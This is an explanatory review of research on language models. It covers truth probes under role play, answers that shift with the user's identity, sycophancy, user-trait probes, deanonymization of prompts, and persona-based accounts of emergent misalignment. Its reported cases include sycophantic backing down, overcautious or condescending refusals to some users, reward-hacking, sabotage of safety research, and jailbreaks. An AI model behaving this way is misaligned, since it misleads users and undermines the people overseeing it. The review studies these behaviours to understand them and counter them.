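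It is less certain whether false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues report that "false" events appear together in news articles about twice as often as chance predicts. But their labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and a statement like "the merger did not take place" may be true. Their test of a real model is more convincing. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. But all the sentences were about which languages people speak, so the model may have just learned from the examples to name a wrong language.

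Consistent falsehood is a harder case, because it looks much like knowledge. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the share

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible wrong solutions)

which is 50% for a network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data. With random errors, the largest network in the main test reached 59%. When all the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, it reached 49%. A different false rule was an exception, at about 56%, so consistency isn't the only thing that matters. But a network trained only to predict text evidently has little reason to prefer the truth to a well-organized error, and an astrologer's claims are often well organized.

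### Do internal measures of truth survive role play?

Current chat models usually state correctly that the Earth orbits the Sun, but they will deny it if asked to speak as Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a role changes what a model represents as true. They assigned 15 historical personas to Llama 3.3 70B and used probes to score false statements that each persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. On their scale, the average ordinary falsehood scores 0 and the average truth scores 1.

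Prompts made the model adopt the characters' identities every time but barely changed what it represented as true. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers moved the old beliefs only 0.05 toward the truth. When Sturgeon and colleagues had these fine-tuned models state an old belief and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the models stood by it only 14% of the time, and they often backed down while staying in character. Some of this may be sycophancy, or giving way to the user, but the same models defended true statements 65% of the time.

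More intensive character training that added a written description of the character's worldview moved the old beliefs by 0.12, and the models defended them 62% of the time. (Some narrow fine-tuning that makes a model misbehave broadly had a larger effect on the probes.) How far a model "believes" its character therefore depends on how developers create the character. One weakness of the probe test is that it presented the statements as the user's words, not the model's.

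von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used falsehoods that models wrote themselves. Three models, the newest of them Gemma 4 31B, played 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The characters' false answers and the default assistant's true ones made up a set of 8,916 responses.

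Most of the eight existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested seemed to work. But every false answer came after a character's prompt and every true one came after the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. They therefore placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt. They also built a test in which only the wrong answer complied with a formatting instruction. The table gives the probability that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance.

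| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two probes did worse than chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The third still worked during role play but failed when truth conflicted with obedience, so it had partly learned to detect whether a model was following instructions. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They designed its training data for the problem in the last column, so its perfect score there is unsurprising. But its success with the characters is good evidence that a probe can still read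 the model's default answer while the model plays someone who disagrees with it.

All of these tests used single questions, and long conversations may be different. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, researchers gave Gemma 3 27B an existing conversation in which a chatbot starts to preach about chakras and call itself a god. A probe for factual answers then ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, although it still worked on general science. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the probe's results flipped as the model took each side. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun had hardly any effect. Nobody has yet tried von Klinski and colleagues' probe on conversations like these.

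Measures built from the roles a model plays can also track a reply's wording rather than its honesty. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations while it played deceptive roles and subtracted the average for honest ones to get a direction. They tested such directions on replies that all read "I do not know the answer." In 78 cases the model knew the answer but hid it because the question was hazardous, and in 112 it was honest. On Llama 3.3 70B, their main persona directions did no better than random ones. A direction based on whether the model knew the answer separated the two kinds of reply on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

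### Is a false statement in character a lie?

An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, because the audience knows it is a play. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role play from their test for a similar reason. But von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie if it contradicts the default assistant's belief. They admit that such statements aren't clear cases of deception, but point out that the user reads the same false content either way.

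That definition is useful for catching misinformation but a poor guide to honesty, because it would count any model that writes a convincing villain as lying. The opposite rule, which excuses anything said in character, is worse. Al Zami and colleagues quote a warning from Marks and colleagues that a model could deceive by switching to an ignorant persona, even though "no persona is ever lying".

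When a model plays a role, whether its false statements mislead a reader can depend on whether the reader knows about the role. A user who asks for a flat-earther's speech knows about it. But companies can assign a persona in a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation, and users often can't see that prompt. People also copy answers without including the prompt. Readers may then be deceived, though the deceiver may be the company or the person who copied the text.

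None of these studies varied what the user knew. Researchers could test this by having a model play a medieval physician for two users, one who asks for a scene for a novel and one who hasn't been told about the role, describes a parent's chest pain and asks what to do. An honest model should stay in character for the first user and drop the role for the second. The retractions that Sturgeon and colleagues observed are only mildly reassuring, because they came after a challenge, and a user who suspects nothing has no reason to challenge the model.

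## Does a model answer differently depending on who it thinks is asking?

The style of a request to a chat model contains author cues, and the user may add more direct ones by mentioning an age, a job or a country. The model could use these cues to tailor its answer to the reader, as a doctor does when explaining a fracture to a child. Or it could match the level of the question. If clumsy questions on the web tend to get poor replies, a model that predicts text well will follow a clumsy question with a poor reply.

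Tailoring and continuing can both make an answer simpler, so a simple answer isn't enough to tell which one produced it. They should produce different answers when the writer isn't the reader. If a barely literate message asks for a summary to give to a heart surgeon, tailoring should produce a summary fit for a surgeon, and continuing should produce one that matches the message. Exam questions also help tell the two apart, because the correct option is the same for every reader, so tailoring is not a good reason to pick a wrong one.

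### Invented users with different schooling

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice versions of the *TruthfulQA* questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. A short first-person biography of the user came before each question. "Dr. Sharon Williams" is a neuroscientist from Boston, "Jimmy" had little schooling in small-town Texas, and "Alexei" comes from a Russian village and writes broken English. On *TruthfulQA*, all three models gave fewer correct answers to the less educated users and to the non-native speakers than when there was no biography.

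Alexei's biography mentions his lack of schooling and is also written in weak English. In a separate experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues isolated the effect of schooling by writing pairs of biographies with identical hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SciQ.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
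|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 points when the user's biography described an Iranian with little schooling, but barely fell for an educated Iranian. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3's score fell at least 11 points with every biography, including the educated American's. This looks more like the distraction that irrelevant personas cause than a judgment about the user. With another set of biographies of educated people, Llama 3 scored about as well as it did with no biography, so the wording of a biography can matter more than the traits it describes.

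Some of Claude's lost points came from refusals. Across all the experiments, it declined to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs, but without a biography it correctly answered the same question with "nuclear". The other two models refused these users less than 2% of the time.

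Some of Claude's replies look like continuations of the biography in the prompt. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude may have treated the biography as a description of its own character, since nothing in the prompt explained what the biography was for. Poole-Dayan and colleagues classify such replies as condescending or mocking, and a user would probably take them that way. In another reply, Claude called the user Alexei and correctly named a bar graph, but in broken English, which is closer to a clumsy attempt to tailor the answer to the user.

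These models are more than two years old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots that remember facts about their users can now add similar information to a conversation without the user retyping it.

### Judging a speaker by dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested what models infer from dialect alone. The researchers paired Twitter posts in African American English with versions in standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be", and compared the probabilities that the model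 gave to various adjectives.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that the 12 models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with negative stereotypes. GPT-4's strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant", but when the prompt named African Americans openly, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as murderers, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when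 it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general dislike of nonstandard writing doesn't explain these results. Larger models understood African American English better but had stronger hidden stereotypes about its speakers. Training with human feedback led models to choose more favorable adjectives when the prompt named African Americans, but had no significant effect on the adjectives they chose in response to the dialect. Training therefore changed what models said when asked openly about the group more than it changed what they inferred from the dialect, which resembles the gap between naming an author and conditioning on one.

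In these experiments the models judged a quoted speaker but didn't answer that speaker's questions, so the study doesn't show that people who write in the dialect get worse answers.

### Traits a user states and traits that only show

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) directly compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect in two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models completed Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others stated no identity but used African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore.

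Stating a Black identity increased refusals and made the completions less similar to the original Wikipedia sentences. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that a stated identity can make the service worse. Writing in dialect instead reduced refusals almost to zero and made the completions slightly more similar to the originals, but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has taught models to react to explicit identity words.

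That explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of request also differed in other ways. Only the stated-identity requests mentioned a job. Each dialect appeared in just one invented sentence, and the African American English version began with "Yo", so a casual tone may have mattered more than the dialect. Similarity to a Wikipedia sentence is also a poor measure of accuracy.

A larger study varied only how well the user wrote. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at controlled levels of skill. They scored content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling) each from 1 to 4. They then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open models.

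The models mostly didn't copy misspellings or grammatical mistakes, but weaker organization or vocabulary in a request led to weaker organization or vocabulary in the response. Each extra point on one of the skill scales raised the response's overall quality by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. If every point adds the same amount, going from the bottom of one skill scale to the top would raise quality by 0.12 to 0.42.

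This looks more like continuing the text than useful tailoring, since someone who asks for help with an email presumably doesn't want it badly organized. But a poorly developed request may also contain less information, which would make any writer's email worse. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had people rate how well 100 of the translations preserved the original meaning. The average was 4.13 out of 5, which is good but leaves room for some lost detail. The model that graded the responses also agreed only moderately with human graders (a correlation of 0.55).

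*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote standard test questions in the styles of different people. Adding attributes to a single persona changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and the persona's education and native language were strongly related to performance on two of the tests. Together, the later studies support the claim that the user's writing affects the answer. They don't repeat the original experiment on the leading models of 2026, so they don't show whether a drop like Claude 3 Opus's still occurs.

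Like a persona prompt, a stated trait can act as an instruction as well as a cue, so its effect is harder to interpret than that of a style cue such as a missing article, which contains no request. A model may treat "I left school at 14" as a request for simple words or, before an unexplained exam question, as a role to play. Researchers could separate the effect of the instruction from that of the cue by attributing the same biography to the user's neighbor, or by adding "Answer as accurately as you would for anyone." If accuracy recovered, the model had been able to answer correctly but had treated the biography as a reason not to.

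### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward views the user has signaled. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of this, which also used invented biographies. In one, a doctoral student at MIT says that private firms have too much influence on language research, then asks whether the model agrees. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view in more than 90% of answers about philosophy and language research.

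The result was about the same for the base model as for versions with up to 1,000 steps of training on human preferences. Perez and colleagues point out that people with similar views often talk to each other online, so a text predictor should produce agreement just by continuing the text. But these questions have no settled answer, and the biography had already given the answer the student preferred.

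*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on tasks where agreeing with the user can be plainly wrong. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users objected to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, the assistants often analyzed it as Plath's, though they could name the real poet when asked.

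They then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two replies. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability of a reply being preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful replies. Training on such judgments can therefore reward flattery without making it the main goal.

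More recent measurements suggest that these two lines of evidence concern different behaviors. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base model to finished release. Dropping an answer after the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. So a base model may echo an opinion in a biography because such texts usually continue that way, while models learn during post-training to give in to objections.

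A model can be right to change its answer after a user objects, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" changes, from right to wrong, from "progressive" ones, from wrong to right. Whether a change makes sense depends on how sure the model was and on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an objection is after a wrong answer than after a right one. Suppose users object to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a ratio of four. If the model was 98% sure, the odds that it is right fall from 49:1 to about 12:1, or 92%, and it should stand by its answer. If it was only 60% sure, the probability falls to 27%, and it should reconsider.

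In Yao and colleagues' study, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when an objection named an alternative answer. The study covered only open models, so it doesn't show how often the leading commercial ones do this.

Other recent tests measure flattery in personal advice, where there may be no correct answer to abandon. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study that found AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. These tests may not all measure the same thing. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy. Their outputs looked much alike, but a probe could separate them perfectly inside the model, though it may partly have recognized different kinds of prompt. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025),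 in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers call replies sycophantic without checking whether people perceive them that way.

### Reading and editing a model's picture of the user

All of this evidence comes from the models' outputs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked inside Llama 2 Chat 13B for information about the user. Few real conversations come with reliable facts about the user, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes to predict these traits from Llama 2 Chat's activations.

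Some of the probes read the activations at the end of the user's last message, before anyone had asked the model to describe the user. Chen and colleagues used these probes to steer the model toward treating the user as one kind of person or the opposite, such as a college graduate or someone with only some schooling. For each trait, they chose 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to each question with the right kinds of user, and guessing would be right half the time.

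| Trait | Best accuracy of the probes | Answers that GPT-4 matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 95% | 97% |

The traits can therefore be read and steered. The model probably uses them in ordinary conversation, but this is less certain because Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of removing them. The invented users may also be stereotypes that are easier to recognize than real people.

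An edit can change the facts a model gives as well as its tone. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

TalkTuner is a chat window that uses these probes to show the model's current estimate of each trait in a panel, where the user can correct it. In a trial with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, participants valued seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers. Users can spot a wrong guess about themselves in a panel like this, but they can't see from it which of the model's statements would have been different with a correct guess.

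### When an answer should depend on the user

Some facts about a user change what the correct answer is. The right dose of a medicine can depend on age, and the right visa depends on citizenship. Other facts change only what is useful to read, such as how much background to include or which option to mention first. For a budget traveler, a useful answer starts with the cheapest connecting flight and adds that direct flights cost more.

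Adapting an answer to a user's traits deprives them of accurate information when it changes a claim that should be the same for everyone. The missing flights to Hawaii and the wrong option on a science exam are examples. A refusal can have the same effect, as when Claude declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. Caution about dangerous requests may justify treating some users differently, but it's hard to see what anyone gained when the model withheld a school science answer that it gave to others.

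A practical check is to ask a model the same question as two different users and compare only the factual claims in its answers. Differences in wording, length or emphasis may serve each user well. If the answers contradict each other, or one omits a warning that both users need, the developer should explain why.

### How much ordinary requests reveal

Models can name familiar writers from unsigned prose and infer the demographics of strangers, but most requests are shorter and plainer than a review or a dating profile. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such requests still reveal who sent them. Some services forward people's prompts to AI companies without their names or network addresses, but the companies still see the text and can compare it with known customers' earlier conversations.

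They simulated this with about 172,500 conversations from 25,357 users of OpenAI's models and about 4,000 from 146 programmers using coding agents. The typical conversation contained only 45 to 58 words from the user. An embedding model turned each conversation into a list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar lists. They attributed each unsigned conversation to the known user with the closest match, unless even that match fell short of a threshold, in which case they treated the sender as unknown.

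The attack correctly linked at least one conversation for about 50% to 75% of the programmers and up to about 10% of the general users. The threshold was set so that at most 10% of unknown users had a conversation wrongly matched to someone. Random guessing reached at most 5% for the programmers and 1% for the general users. The programmers' figure comes from only about 30 people. Older records made the attack less successful.

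The "at least one conversation" standard makes it easier for an attacker to succeed. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of being linked, someone with ten conversations would have a 65% chance of at least one match. The standard is still a sensible measure of risk, because one match can be enough to attach a name to a sensitive question.

Rewriting the prompts in a uniform style, or replacing names and removing habits such as emoji, barely reduced the success rate. This suggests that much of the signal is in what people ask about. Programmers return to the same project for weeks, which would help explain why they were easier to link even after Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses and project names.

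The attack used a separate embedding model and a database of past conversations. It shows that ordinary requests contain enough information to link some users, but not that a chat model extracts this information while answering. A much rougher guess about the user may affect the reply more. Llama 2 said there were no direct flights to Hawaii when it had no user's name, only an edited estimate of the user's social class.

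## How does training change the character a model writes as?

Training changes a model's weights, so it affects every later conversation, whereas a cue in a prompt affects only one. The persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues, holds that a language model learns to simulate a huge number of characters in pre-training, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. According to the theory, post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and fills in its traits, but the Assistant is still a character like the others.

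Marks and colleagues credit the idea to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others. Their version is useful mainly for predicting the effects of training. If developers train a model to give a certain answer to a certain request, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would answer that way, even in situations unrelated to the request.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

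In its strictest form, the theory treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

Training updates the mixture weights by the same formula, but the new weights persist after the text is gone. In an invented example, the Assistant could be any of three programmers. A user asks for ordinary code, and the training answer has a hidden security hole.

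| Programmer | Probability before training | Chance of writing the hole | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 97% | 1% | 52% | 3% |
| Careless | 2% | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 27% | 74% |

Two examples are enough to make the malicious programmer the most probable of the three. But if the user had asked for a security hole to show students, all three programmers would have written one, so the answer would give no evidence about which of them the Assistant is.

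The strict version is too simple. It implies that ten such examples would raise the probability of the malicious programmer above 99.9%, yet models trained on thousands of insecure answers still behave well much of the time. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version too strong for the evidence.

Descriptions of a character in the training text can also change how a model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training included no examples of Pangolin's replies, but when the researchers told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. Unlike in the proposed experiment with the invented writer Hale, the model was given the character's name. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions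 of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text, and the finished assistant behaved better or worse accordingly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In a control experiment, the requests included an educational reason for wanting insecure code, and the model trained on them did not become broadly hostile. The theory predicts this difference because a helpful programmer would also write insecure code for a class.

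The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For instance, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

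GPT-4o had written the wrong advice on instruction, so the training might have copied a bad character from one model into another. Wang and colleagues tested this by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment, and in its reasoning the model sometimes took on a "bad boy persona" or mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT". Because the scores contained no text to copy, the model probably already had such characters to draw on.

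Marks and colleagues describe a result from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did from 1876 to 1889. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century, and the model's other answers changed to match. This is hard to explain as a general loss of good behavior, because nothing in the training was harmful.

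Other cases are harder for the theory to explain. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some broad misalignment, while training it to express popular tastes did not. Few people would expect a fan of bad recorder music to be malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless detects ill intent in such answers, but this is an explanation after the fact, and someone who already knows the result can usually think of a sort of person who fits it. A stricter test would have people, or the base model, list the traits that each set of training answers implies before anyone trains on it.

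### Explaining bad behavior away

If bad behavior can be innocent when someone requests it, developers can add such a request to the training data on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they begin each training example with a short instruction that calls for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math solutions written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

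The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked in the same way. It almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by insecure code, by cheating on tasks and by the unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. An instruction describing the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the errors did not, so the instruction's meaning matters.

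Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish with the instruction "You are Bob". This kept Spanish from spreading to other prompts about as well as an instruction that explicitly mentioned Spanish. "You are Alice" did less to keep the capitals from spreading. The Bob result is good evidence that a model can use what it knows about a character to interpret new training examples, but the Alice result shows that it doesn't do so reliably.

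Tan and colleagues explain inoculation by how surprising an answer is to the model, without referring to characters. Training changes the weights more when an answer is surprising. The instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to adopt it everywhere. This is close to the Bayesian explanation, since an answer that the request fully explains is weak evidence about anything else.

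Inoculation doesn't remove the trait, since some system prompts, including ones that only mentioned writing code, could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only when training on example answers, but Marks and colleagues report a similar result for a Claude model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, and explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented both. Training a model to cheat doesn't always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

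### Measuring a trait inside the network

*Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a way to measure traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To get a vector for evil, the researchers average a model's activations under a system prompt that calls for evil behavior and subtract the average under one that calls for kindness. Karvonen made the chess model's skill vector in much the same way. According to Marks and colleagues, adding such a vector to the model's activations produces the trait, and the same vector responds to system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data. Developers can therefore use it to check whether training is moving a model toward a trait they don't want.

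Wang and colleagues searched for relevant traits without choosing them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen strongly after training on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

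In ordinary web text, the most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers did not yet show any misalignment.

Several of the other features respond to sarcasm and satire, which gives the theory some unexpected support. Absurdly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, could come from a villain or from someone joking. Models trained on such advice had more active sarcasm features than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and gave more absurd answers. A general push toward harm wouldn't explain that difference, but Wang and colleagues ran the comparison only once per dataset.

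Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the characters come from pre-training. But a feature that responds to villains' lines may represent hostile language rather than a person.

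*Whether, Not Which* (2026) provides weaker support. It reports that probes read emotion from base models as well as from chat models. This shows that post-training didn't create this emotion information, but not that a model uses it to play a character.

### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the Assistant's position among 275 other characters, from editors to leviathans. They had three open models answer 240 questions as each character and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the largest difference between roles ran from fantastical or dramatic ones, such as the bard and the ghost, to ones such as the reviewer and the consultant. The default Assistant was close to the professional extreme. This difference suggested a simple measure:

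Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the other roles

Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The axis is consistent with G.'s finding that distinctive personas judge authorship by comparison with the Assistant.

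Lu and colleagues also added the axis to the base versions of two models and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned.

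A model can drift away from the Assistant character during a conversation. In simulated chats, models stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its last reply. Drift may therefore depend more on what the user has just asked than on earlier drift, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

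To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the model's position on the axis. If h is the list of activations and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the corrected activations are

h′ = h + v × max(τ − h · v, 0)

The formula changes nothing while the position h · v is above the minimum. When the position falls below the minimum, the formula adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up. Lu and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks assigned the model harmful roles and succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without the correction. The correction cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The benefit could be smaller on new prompts, because they used these same tests to choose the best settings.

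### How training differs from a prompt

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when someone removes it. Training can change both how probable a character is at the start of a conversation and what that character does. In Sturgeon and colleagues' work on historical personas, prompts barely changed what the model represented as true, while intensive character training changed it more.

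The effects of training can still be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. If the original training had mainly selected a different character, a little evidence for the old one could plausibly select it again. But a simpler explanation is also possible, that the original training was brief and made a shallow change that more training could undo.

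In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) directly compared training with prompting. They made four models misbehave in three ways and had GPT-5.4 score the answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were. They also used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the insecure-code training data.

| Method | Average evilness | Correlation between evilness and distance |
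|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| System prompt asking for evil behavior | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The trained models behaved worst on questions that resembled their training data. The system prompt produced more evil answers overall, but on average those answers depended little on this resemblance. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. However, the system prompt's results varied widely between models. For Olmo 3.1 32B, it gave a correlation of −0.66, slightly stronger than the −0.65 from training.

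### Could a simpler account of generalization be enough?

Neural networks often apply what they learn to similar inputs, which we would expect even without a theory of character. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because they grouped questions in sets of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise report that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward.

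Distance helps predict which questions will get bad answers, but it doesn't explain why those answers are hostile. A model trained to leave security holes in code might have only become worse at answering other questions, but it expressed hostility to people. The persona theory explains this hostility better than it explains why some questions get worse answers than others. But a persona could behave worse in some settings than in others, as people do, so both accounts could be right.

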